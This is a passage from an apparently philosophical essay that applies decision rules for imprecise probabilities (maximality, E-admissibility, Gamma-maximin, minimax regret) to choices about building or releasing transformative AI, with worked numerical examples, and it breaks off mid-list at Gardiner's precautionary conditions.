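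Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner extend this work in *The Economics of p(doom)* to cover delayed as well as immediate extinction. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If the AI takes over, consumption grows by about 30 percent a year if it shares human goals, and everyone dies if it doesn't.

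The planner measures welfare at consumption level *C* by

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Death brings welfare to 0.

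Let *W*₀ be the total discounted welfare without the AI, and *W*₁ the total if the AI is safe. Building it is better when (1 − *x*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it comes to the following:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
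| 1 | About 45% |
| 1.5 | About 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The first row looks absurd. It arises because welfare in that case grows faster than discounting shrinks it, which makes *W*₁ infinite. Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as realistic, citing studies of how people trade off consumption. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. If the annual risk of extinction kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build the AI. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios, unless it was almost completely safe.

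A planner who accepts a large risk may still care a lot about reducing it. If θ is 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two main thresholds, 97 percent and 0.28 percent, are so far apart that most disagreement about the probability of catastrophe doesn't change the result of either model. The median expert's forecasts for 2100, 2 to 10 percent, fall between them. Even if the credal set ran from 1 to 50 percent, launching would be better on every distribution in Bostrom's basic model and worse on every distribution for a planner with θ at 1.5. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what is valuable.

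Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and nearly all of them will be dead within a century if nothing changes. The planner counts the whole future of humanity, which goes on without AI because new people replace those who die. Bostrom's own formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the population stays constant and a year of a future person's life counts as much as a year of a living person's. Longer individual lives then add nothing to the total, because someone else would have lived those years. The mortality terms drop out, and launching is better only if

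*x* < 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁.

If life after the launch is no better than life now, no risk of extinction is worth taking. If it is twice as good, a risk below 50 percent is worth taking.

How much better life can get then depends on how welfare grows with consumption. When θ is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2. The thresholds that Growiec and Prettner report are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000, on a scale where a life at 1 has no value. People today would then already have about 99.5 percent of the maximum welfare. Even unlimited wealth could add only about half a percent, so it could not justify a greater risk of extinction than that.

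The starting value is hard to believe because it would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could fall to $1 a year before life stopped being worth living. If consumption instead started at 100 times the level at which life has no value, the same calculation with θ at 1.5 would give a threshold of about 6 percent. That is still far below Bostrom's 97 percent but above many experts' estimates of the risk. The conclusion "almost completely safe" therefore depends on how far people now live above the level at which life has no value, as well as on their aversion to risk.

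The planner's model also leaves out longer lives, which produce nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's model. Jones found that a planner would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favor building the AI, but point out that AI might also increase other dangers, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom strongly criticizes Bostrom's way of counting because it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. Haggstrom suspects that most people, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent. Overriding them for their own good would be paternalism on an enormous scale. Haggstrom would want the consent of a solid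 majority of the world's population first, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom answers part of this in advance. He says openly that the paper considers only the interests of existing people and leaves other perspectives for later work. He also suggests that people's love for their children and grandchildren, which favors waiting, may roughly balance their love for their parents and grandparents, which favors haste. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that the focus on existing people might be one part of a more complex moral view and was not a stance to endorse all things considered. Haggstrom finds such disclaimers too convenient, because readers may take the conclusion as advice anyway.

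The disclaimers limit what the 97 percent figure can establish, but they don't address the point about consent. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Under the simple formula, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would think this justified the launch to the 97, so even if an expected total shows that a gamble is good on average, it doesn't show that anyone may impose it.

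### Turning an interval into a number

The company in the release example has agreed on the values of its outcomes but still has to choose a probability. Three ways of choosing one between 0.02 and 0.25 lead to three different decisions.

| Choice of *p* | Value of *p* | Full release | Limited release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | 0.135 | −35 | −1 | Withholding |
| Geometric mean | 0.071 | 29 | 14 | Full release |
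| A round number | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | Limited release |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two endpoints. The result depends on which proposition the company starts from, although the method may seem natural when the uncertainty covers more than a factor of ten, as it does here. The probability that the system is *safe* lies between 0.75 and 0.98, and the geometric mean of those numbers is about 0.857. That leaves about 0.143 for danger, so the company should withhold.

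The company can remove the inconsistency by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of danger run from 2:98 to 25:75, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of 0.076 whichever proposition comes first. At that probability, full release is again the best option. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the company should prefer odds to the plain midpoint.

The midpoint has a similar weakness. The company could describe the same interval as "from 1 in 50 to 1 in 4." The midpoint of 50 and 4 is 27, and a probability of 1 in 27 is about 0.037, which makes full release worth 63.

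With more than two possibilities, the midpoints may not form a probability distribution. Suppose a system must be exactly one of safe, open to misuse or impossible to control, and three experts each give 0.6 to a different possibility and 0.2 to each of the others. If the credal set consists of their three opinions, each possibility's probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.4, so the three midpoints add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

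Consistency therefore rules out some methods, but it leaves several that disagree with each other. Spreading weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example, gave 0.091. This is so close to the boundary between full and limited release that the expected values of the two options differ by about 0.1.

Evidence about the experts' track records could justify choosing one value over another, but it would also shrink the credal set. The difficulty remains if the values left in the set after using all that evidence still lead to different decisions.

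### Identifying with one number

A company might admit that its evidence doesn't single out a probability but use one anyway. As Lennertz explains, the philosopher Sarah Moss defends this kind of response. Moss holds that whenever someone with an imprecise credence acts, they must "identify" with one of the precise credences it contains. No general rule determines which one, and a rational person may identify with different ones at different times.

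In Moss's example, an elderly mother must move in with one of her two children. After much agonizing, one of them decides that she would probably be happiest in their home. Since she likes taking the bus, they refuse to trade five bus tickets for a friend's 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, they come to think that she would be happier with their sister in a distant city. They will want to fly there often, so they refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have left them one ticket better off, but Moss argues that they have simply changed their mind about a hard question, and that this can be rational.

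On Lennertz's more exact account, to identify with a credence of 0.10 is to *accept*, for the purpose of deciding, that the probability is 0.10, while the underlying credence stays imprecise. A person can accept something without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defense. Similarly, someone planning a building project may accept that every subcontractor will charge the top of their estimated range. Acceptance can vary with the situation and depend on practical needs, and it is partly under a person's control.

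A person usually should not accept a number outside the range of their credence, though Lennertz allows exceptions. Someone whose credence in rain runs from about 51 to 55 percent may accept 50 percent to simplify the calculation, provided it makes no significant difference to the answer. A person also should not keep switching between numbers, because the purpose of accepting one is to be able to deliberate and act. In the rain example, it would be irrational to accept 0.8 just long enough to refuse bet A and then 0.1 to refuse bet B. The defense of imprecise credences against Elga's argument depends on this second limit, since Moss and Lennertz have no rule that forbids every such pair of refusals.

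The proposal plausibly explains how the company could use a number without pretending that the evidence supports it. It also usefully demands that if the company accepts 0.07 when it decides on the release, it not accept 0.20 the next day, with no new evidence, when it negotiates with an insurer. But 0.07, 0.10 and 0.135 are all inside the company's interval, so it may accept any of them and thereby justify any of the three options.

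The proposal also doesn't settle which reasons may influence the company's choice of number. Lennertz allows practical considerations to affect what a person accepts. That seems harmless when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but if the company accepted 0.07 because its investors wanted a quick release, the people exposed to the danger could fairly object that the investors' wishes are irrelevant to whether the system is dangerous.

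The company could offer a better practical reason for a high number, as the builder can. It makes sense for the builder to plan for high prices because running out of money halfway through a project is worse than having some left over. But the release example already counts the harm of a dangerous system as −900. If the company also raises *p* because that harm would be severe, it counts the severity twice. It may have good reasons to be that cautious, but it is then no longer maximizing expected value on its best guess.

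## The maximality rule

If nothing singles out a value of *p*, the company could keep the whole credal set and ask which options it can exclude. Under maximality, an option is permitted unless some one alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution in the set. In symbols, option *f* is permitted if the company has no other option *g* for which

E_P(*g*) > E_P(*f*) for every *P* in *C*.

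The rule forbids *f* only if a single alternative beats it on every distribution in the credal set. If *g* beats *f* on some distributions and a third option beats *f* on the others, *f* is still permitted. When the list of options is finite, the rule always permits at least one. When the credal set contains only one distribution, the rule amounts to maximizing expected value.

In his 1970 work on collective choice, the economist Amartya Sen used the same idea for people who cannot rank every pair of options. For Sen, an option is maximal if the chooser prefers no available alternative to it. The statistician Peter Walley later applied the idea to sets of probabilities. Troffaes explains that, in Walley's version, someone who prefers *g* to *f* would pay something to have *g* instead.

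### Incomparable options

Under maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every admissible distribution. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) defines indifference as equal expected value on every distribution. If neither condition holds, the options are incomparable.

Incomparable options are not equally good. Full release with a bonus of 10 is better than full release without it on every distribution. Yet when *p* runs from 0.02 to 0.25, neither version is comparable with withholding. If incomparable options were equally good, both versions would be as good as withholding and therefore as good as each other, but the version with the bonus is better.

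De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, treats the surviving options as ones that cannot be distinguished using the available information. They have not been rejected, which is weaker than being recommended.

### The company's permitted options

To apply the rule, the company compares its options in pairs.

| Comparison | Difference in expected value | At *p* = 0.02 | At *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
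| Full release minus withholding | 100 − 1000*p* | 80 | −150 |
| Limited release minus withholding | 30 − 230*p* | 25.4 | −27.5 |
| Full release minus limited release | 70 − 770*p* | 54.6 | −122.5 |

The difference between each pair of options changes sign inside the interval, so no option beats another on the whole credal set, and maximality permits all three. Each option is best somewhere in the interval because the thresholds of 0.091 and 0.130 both lie inside it. The differences are linear in *p*, so the company needs to check only the two endpoints to apply maximality.

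Better evidence could narrow the interval and exclude some options.

| Interval for *p* | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.25 | All three |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Full release |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | Full release or limited release |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Limited release or withholding |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Withholding |

Narrowing the credal set can remove permitted options but never add any. The rule can also give partial guidance. If *p* lies between 0.10 and 0.25, the company knows it should not release the system to everyone, but cannot tell whether limited release is better than withholding.

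The result can depend on which options the company has thought of. Suppose *p* lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If the only options are full release and withholding, both are permitted, since the difference in their expected values ranges from 20 to −20. Limited release has a positive expected value throughout this interval, so adding it excludes withholding. Full release is still permitted because it is better than limited release when *p* is 0.08. A company that considers only full release and withholding may therefore conclude that it is permitted to withhold, even though limited release is better than withholding on every distribution.

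### Interval dominance and E-admissibility

Interval dominance, a similar rule that uses the same credal set, excludes an option only if some alternative's lower expectation is above that option's upper expectation. Because each option's range is calculated separately, the rule can keep options that maximality excludes. When *p* lies between 0.02 and 0.08, full release has an expected value between 20 and 80, and limited release between 11.6 and 25.4. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps limited release, although full release is better by at least 8.4 under every distribution in the set.

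Maximality permits an option *f* if, for each rival, there is some distribution in the credal set on which *f* does at least as well. The distribution can differ from rival to rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single distribution on which *f* does at least as well as every rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, and the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

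Troffaes's six bets on a coin separate all three rules. Let *h* be the probability of heads, which lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected value at *h* = 0.28 | At *h* = 0.70 | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | None |
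| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Option 4 never does better than 2.30, and option 5 always yields 2.35, so every rule excludes option 4. Option 6 can reach 2.78, which is enough for interval dominance to keep it. But option 1 has an expected value of 4*h*, and option 6 has one of 4.1*h* − 0.3(1 − *h*), or 4.4*h* − 0.3. The difference is

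4*h* − (4.4*h* − 0.3) = 0.3 − 0.4*h*,

which falls from 0.188 at *h* = 0.28 to 0.02 at *h* = 0.70. It is always positive, so maximality excludes option 6.

Option 5 beats option 3 only when *h* is below 0.35, and it beats option 2 only when *h* is above 0.4125. It never beats both at the same value of *h*, so it is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it because no single rival beats it throughout the interval.

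Troffaes suggests interval dominance as a quick first filter because, with six options, it takes 12 calculations of a lower or upper expectation, compared with 30 for maximality.

### Options that are best on no distribution

An obvious objection to maximality is that it permits option 5, which is not best on any admissible distribution. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, gives a sharper case. Someone's credence in a proposition ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They can save 100 lives if the proposition is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Maximality permits saving the one life, because each of the other options might save less than one life in expectation, but Thornley thinks this choice is wrong.

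The possibility of randomizing supports this judgment. Flipping a fair coin to decide which of the two larger bets to take saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the probability of the proposition, which is better than saving one life. Similarly, choosing Troffaes's option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 is worth 2.40 on every distribution, which is better than option 5. Once such lotteries are among the options, maximality also excludes saving one life and option 5, and so agrees with E-admissibility.

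The general result requires the credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose instead that the company takes only two experts seriously, who put *p* at 0.02 and 0.25, and has no reason to admit the values in between. Full release is best at 0.02 and withholding is best at 0.25. Limited release is best at neither value, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because limited release beats withholding at 0.02 and full release at 0.25.

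No lottery between full release and withholding does better than limited release on both experts' views. If the lottery gives full release a probability of *w*, it is worth 80*w* on the first expert's view and −150*w* on the second's, so *w* would have to be both above about 0.32 and below about 0.18. Limited release looks like a sensible compromise in this case, and E-admissibility seems too strict in ruling it out.

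Jesse Clifton is also uneasy about the lotteries. After the coin lands, the person in Thornley's example holds one of the two large bets, and neither is preferable to the certain life under maximality, so the reason for flipping the coin seems to have disappeared. Thornley replies that it can make sense to prefer a lottery to its possible results. An impartial person might be indifferent between giving a benefit to Amy and giving it to Bobby, but still prefer to flip a coin because that is fairer. The example illustrates the general possibility well, but fairness plays no part in the choice between the bets.

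Mogensen offers two reasons to prefer maximality to E-admissibility. One is that in Ellsberg's urn problem, people usually choose bets I and IV, and no single probability distribution fits both choices. That pair of preferences therefore conflicts with E-admissibility, while Mogensen holds that maximality allows it. The advantage is small, since both rules permit either bet in each separate choice. E-admissibility also permits bets I and IV together when a player chooses one bet from each pair at the same time. The combination is worth $100 on every distribution, which ties for best when black and yellow are equally likely.

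Mogensen's other reason seems better. Maximality is based on comparisons between two options, and adding a third never changes which of the first two is preferable. E-admissibility is not based on such comparisons. It permits option 5 when the only alternative is option 2, and when the only alternative is option 3, but not when both are available.

### Mogensen's argument about charity

Mogensen uses the rule to challenge people who rank charities by how much good they do. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. For someone who wants only to do the most good, the choice may seem obvious. The argument that it isn't has four premises:

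1. The evidence about the long-run effects of a donation does not fix a single probability distribution, so a rational donor has a credal set.
2. Maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out, so people should avoid conclusions that conflict with it.
3. On any reasonable distribution, nearly all the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their long-run effects.
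4. The donor's credal set includes at least one distribution on which giving to Make-A-Wish does more good.

If all four are true, a donor who cares only about the total good is not required to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

The premise about long-run effects depends on the size of the possible future. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The estimate assumes a future of about 10¹⁶ lives, all counted equally. If saving children from malaria changes the risk of extinction by even that much, in either direction, the change matters far more than the lives saved today. People who give less weight to the distant future can reject this premise.

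The premise about the width of the credal set is harder to assess. Greaves's bednet example depended on whether a larger population is good or bad. Mogensen adds that studies disagree even about whether saving children's lives increases the population, because parents may respond by having fewer children, and that any change in population size could raise or lower the risk of extinction. Mogensen admits that none of this proves that a rational credal set must include a distribution favoring Make-A-Wish, since there is no accepted theory of how wide such sets should be, and so the premise rests largely on intuition.

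Mogensen expects the argument to apply to GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-run future would escape it, because there is little evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. Adding more charities to the comparison could still change the verdict on Make-A-Wish. If bednets are bad because they increase the population, family planning might be a better use of the money than granting wishes. E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish if some alternative is better on each distribution, even if it is not the same one each time, whereas maximality requires a single alternative that is better on all of them.

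Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings are correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports them and properly accounts for both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty.

### Permission to release and permission to stop

A frontier AI developer that judges its options by their total consequences is in a similar position. Releasing a system might do far more good or harm in the long run than anyone can measure in the first few years. Maximality permits both releasing and withholding it if the credal set includes one distribution on which releasing is better and another on which withholding is better, and no third option beats either of them on every distribution in the set.

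The company could then truthfully say that release was permissible given its evidence, but not that it was required, or that a rival who withheld a similar system had made a mistake. Likewise, its critics could not show that release was irrational merely by describing a plausible way for it to do more harm than good.

This permission concerns expected value only. A law, a promise or the rights of the people at risk could still forbid the release, and the rule doesn't settle how to choose among permitted options. Ignorance also makes this permission easier to get. If more testing would show that *p* lies between 0.15 and 0.25, a company that skips the tests keeps an option that testing would rule out.

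Being best on one distribution is also weak support for an option. *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred 2026) reports the judges' comments on an essay contest that included Thornley's argument. One judge pointed out that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one admissible distribution and terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. The judge would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

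### Does the rule permit too much?

Critics worry that maximality would permit nearly everything. Having children makes a person happier on some plausible distributions but not on others, so the rule permits either choice. The same could be true of many public policies, because social science rarely settles which one is best. Some philosophers, including Richard Chappell, take Mogensen's result about charities as a reason to reject the kind of credences that lead to it.

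Permitting people either to have children or not is not absurd, and most people already think both choices are reasonable. Ordinary decisions also tend to have narrower aims than improving the whole future. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni notes that no plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the sidewalk, so the rule gives clear guidance to someone who wants to avoid injury. DiGiovanni attributes the lack of guidance elsewhere to the ambition of improving everything that will ever happen, and thinks that changing one's credences to get a more comfortable answer would be motivated reasoning.

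That reply is convincing about sidewalks, but Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that it leads to a different problem. Suppose an action has a local benefit of 10 on every distribution and long-run effects worth anything from −*k* to *k*. When *k* is 9.9, the total ranges from 0.1 to 19.9, and maximality requires the action over doing nothing. When *k* is 10.1, the total ranges from −0.1 to 20.1, and doing nothing is permitted. The requirement suddenly disappears as the person looks further ahead and *k* grows. If we also count remote possibilities that nobody has imagined, even the requirement to take everyday precautions may disappear.

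Some of these long-run effects cancel in expectation, like those of helping an old lady across the road, so they would not widen the range. The sudden change is harder to explain away. Any rule for a yes-or-no decision must change its answer somewhere. Someone with a best guess switches from full release to withholding at *p* = 0.10, where they consider the two options almost equally good. Under maximality, the requirement can disappear even when the action's expected value ranges from just below zero to 20 above it.

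### How many distributions, and by how much

Maximality also ignores how many distributions favor an option and how strongly. DiGiovanni's discussion of a pause in AI development uses a credence of roughly 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause would lower the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's future. Suppose that supporting a pause is worth +1 if it lowers the risk and −1 if it raises it, opposing a pause has the opposite values, and doing neither is worth 0. The expected value of supporting a pause then runs from −0.1 to 0.3. Most of this interval is positive, but maximality permits all three options. It would still permit all three if the credence ran from 0.45 to 0.99.

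Critics go too far when they object that a person with such a credence might as well have said "fifty-fifty," because the sweetening test showed a difference between the two. The lean in the interval also affects how much evidence would settle the question. Moving the whole interval up by 0.06 would make supporting the pause the only permitted option, but the interval would have to move down by more than 0.15 to make opposing it the only permitted option. Until such evidence arrives, however, the lean makes no difference to what the person may do.

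Vinding gives a more disturbing example. A group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. A defender could reply that people who find this outrageous are treating the bad end of the range as much less plausible than the rest. If they have grounds for that, the credal set should reflect those grounds, and the range may no longer include the added nanosecond. But if the set is as described, a defender has to accept that doing nothing is permissible, which seems a serious problem for maximality.

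Counting distributions would not be a good remedy, because the count depends on the scale, just as an evenly weighted average does. On an ordinary scale, about 35 percent of the company's interval favors full release over withholding, compared with about 64 percent on a logarithmic scale.

Vinding suggests measuring *degrees* of support instead. When an option's expected value, compared with doing nothing, can be either positive or negative, its degree of support is

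(lower expectation + upper expectation) ÷ (upper expectation − lower expectation).

This gives about −0.30 for full release and −0.04 for limited release, so the company would have some reason to withhold. Between two actions, Vinding's example of a graded rule favors the one whose range has the higher midpoint, unless one action is better on every distribution. In the release example, this produces the same ranking as a best guess of 0.135.

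One of the contest's judges objected that adding the same background effects to both actions can reverse such a ranking. Suppose action A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four distributions, and action B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoint of A's range is 0 and that of B's is −1, so the graded rule favors A. Now add a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 whichever action the person chooses. A is then worth 0, −2, 0 and 0, with a midpoint of −1, while B is worth −1, −1, 1 and −1, with a midpoint of 0. The rule now favors B, although the difference between the actions has not changed on any distribution.

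Under the graded rule, the company's choice between releasing and withholding could depend on background events that it cannot influence and that would be the same either way. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because people have expectations about total outcomes and background events affect those. For a developer, it would be a serious defect. Maximality avoids it by comparing options one probability distribution at a time, so anything common to both options cancels out.

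## Gamma-maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximality allows the company to release its system to everyone, release it to a few users or withhold it. Gamma-maximin is more cautious and usually selects a single option, the one with the highest lower expectation. An option's lower expectation is its smallest expected value across the credal set, the set of distributions that statisticians traditionally call Gamma. In the release example, the lower expectations are −150 for full release, −27.5 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so the company withholds the system.

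An older rule, plain maximin, ignores probabilities and ranks options by their worst outcomes. The worst outcomes here are −900, −200 and 0, so a company using maximin would also withhold. The two rules lead to different choices when the evidence is reassuring. If tests showed that *p* lay between 0.02 and 0.08, the lower expectations would be 20, 11.6 and 0, and a company using Gamma-maximin would choose full release. A company using maximin would still withhold, even if *p* were one in a million, because a loss of 900 would still be possible.

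Maximality always permits the option that Gamma-maximin selects, because if another option did better on every distribution, its lower expectation would also be higher. E-admissibility sometimes rules out the Gamma-maximin choice. For example, among the six coin bets that Troffaes compares, Gamma-maximin selects option 5, a certain payoff of 2.35, which is not E-admissible.

### The axioms behind the rule

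In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the conditions a person's preferences must meet for gamma-maximin to describe them. The person ranks acts, whose results depend on the state of the world, and can mix two acts by letting a lottery decide between them.

Several of the axioms also appear in expected utility theory. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive. An act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good. The ranking is also continuous, so no act is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If *f* is better than *g* and *g* is better than *h*, a lottery that gives *f* with a high enough probability and *h* otherwise is still better than *g*.

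The standard theory adds an independence axiom. Someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and any third act to a mixture of *g* and that act in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, meaning that it gives the same result in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

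Ellsberg's urn shows why the weaker axiom makes sense for a cautious person. A $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of $0. If the player tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, the chance of winning is half of 60/90, or 1/3, whatever the mixture of colors, so the expectation is $33.33 on every distribution. Mixing the two bets can improve on both because they hedge each other. Mixing a bet with a fixed sum of money provides no hedge, so it gives the player no reason to change a preference.

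Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if, for some utility scale and some set of distributions, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility on the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

This elegant result supports the company less than it may seem to. The theorem derives a set of distributions from preferences, and that set need not be the one the evidence supports. Someone who has good evidence but is pessimistic by temperament could satisfy every axiom. The theorem also requires people to rank any two acts, which is a problem for those who adopted credal sets because they could not make all such comparisons. They need a further reason to think that every pair of acts is comparable and that the lower expectation is the right basis for comparing them.

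### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another cautious rule, and it gives a different answer. An option's regret under a distribution is the best option's expected value minus its own. The company chooses the option whose largest regret across the credal set is smallest.

| Option | Regret at *p* = 0.02 | at *p* = 0.10 | at *p* = 0.25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 7 | 150 | 150 |
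| Limited release | 54.6 | 0 | 27.5 | 54.6 |
| Withholding | 80 | 7 | 0 | 80 |

Under minimax regret, the company should therefore choose limited release. Gamma-maximin favors withholding, which has the best lower expectation because it can never be worth less than 0. But Gamma-maximin does not count the gain the company forgoes by withholding. If *p* is 0.02, that gain is 80, and minimax regret counts it the same as a loss of 80.

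Supporters of precaution disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret expresses it better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the lake will recover only with the treatment, others think it will recover anyway, and others think it will die regardless. If the lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to animals −5, treatment is worth −5, −5 or −17 respectively, and doing nothing is worth −12, 0 or −12. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the worst outcome of treatment is −17. Minimax regret recommends treatment, because its largest regret is 5 and the largest regret of doing nothing is 7. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the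 worst case and defends maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

Minimizing maximum regret can require drastic action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components and found the best emissions policy for each. They then calculated how each policy would perform if each of the other models were correct. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximized expected welfare, with all the models considered equally likely, eliminated them nearly 30 years later.

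The difference arose because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused around four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the maximum regret was about 15 times as high. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. In the release example the two mistakes differ less, with a largest regret of 150 for full release and 80 for withholding, and a compromise is available.

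Under minimax regret, oddly, removing an option the company would reject anyway can change its choice between the others. With all three options available, the company rejects full release and chooses limited release over withholding, because their largest regrets are 54.6 and 80. If a law then forbids full release, those regrets fall to 27.5 and 25.4, so the company withholds. This violates the principle, described in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024), that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear. Gamma-maximin satisfies the principle because an option's lower expectation does not depend on what else the company could do.

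### Relying on the worst estimate

Both kinds of release have their lowest expected value at *p* = 0.25, so a company using Gamma-maximin makes the same choice as one whose best guess is 0.25, without having to believe that figure. This is more honest than raising its best guess to reflect the severity of the possible harm, because the company leaves its credence alone and is openly cautious in its choice. But it gives up the same benefits. If a full release were worth 290 instead of 100 when safe, its expected value would be 266.2 at *p* = 0.02 and −7.5 at *p* = 0.25, and the company would still have to withhold.

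Troffaes compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the admissible distribution that hurts the player most. The comparison makes some sense for misuse, because people who want to use the system to attack others will look for its weaknesses. It makes less sense for hidden faults, because whether they exist does not depend on how much damage they would do to the company's plans.

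The verdict also depends on where the credal set ends. The next table keeps the lower bound at 0.02 and varies the upper bound.

| Upper bound of *p* | Gamma-maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.091 | Full release | Full release |
| 0.091 to 0.130 | Limited release | Full release |
| 0.130 to 0.155 | Withholding | Full release |
| 0.155 to 0.478 | Withholding | Limited release |
| Above 0.478 | Withholding | Withholding |

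Under Gamma-maximin, raising the upper bound from 0.12 to 0.14 rules out limited release, whatever the lower bound is. If the company admits every expert's estimate to the credal set, the most pessimistic expert can determine the choice alone. An optimist has no comparable influence, because reducing the lower bound from 0.02 to 0 does not change the choice. Minimax regret depends on both bounds, and would switch from limited release to withholding if the interval ran from about 0.073 to 0.25. Vague bounds are a problem for anyone who uses credal sets, but the problem seems most serious for a rule whose result can depend on one bound alone.

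If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality would permit all three options, while Gamma-maximin would still select only withholding. Widening the credal set can lower an option's lower expectation but never raise it, so a company cannot make its release look better by knowing less about it. This is an attractive feature in a rule for developers, although Gamma-maximin can also favor refusing free information in some sequences of choices. A drawback is that the verdict does not show how much evidence lies behind it. A company would withhold whether it knew that *p* was at least 0.15 or knew nothing about *p*.

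### Gardiner's conditions

Governments and campaigners express a similar caution through the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, United Nations members agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Neither statement gives exact guidance to a developer with conflicting evidence.

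The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more definite version in 2006, based on maximin. As Sunstein reports, Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the second pays $50 or earns the player a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most of us would take the second. Gardiner does not think that maximin is right in general, and limits it to cases that meet three conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls:

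1. The people choosing have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
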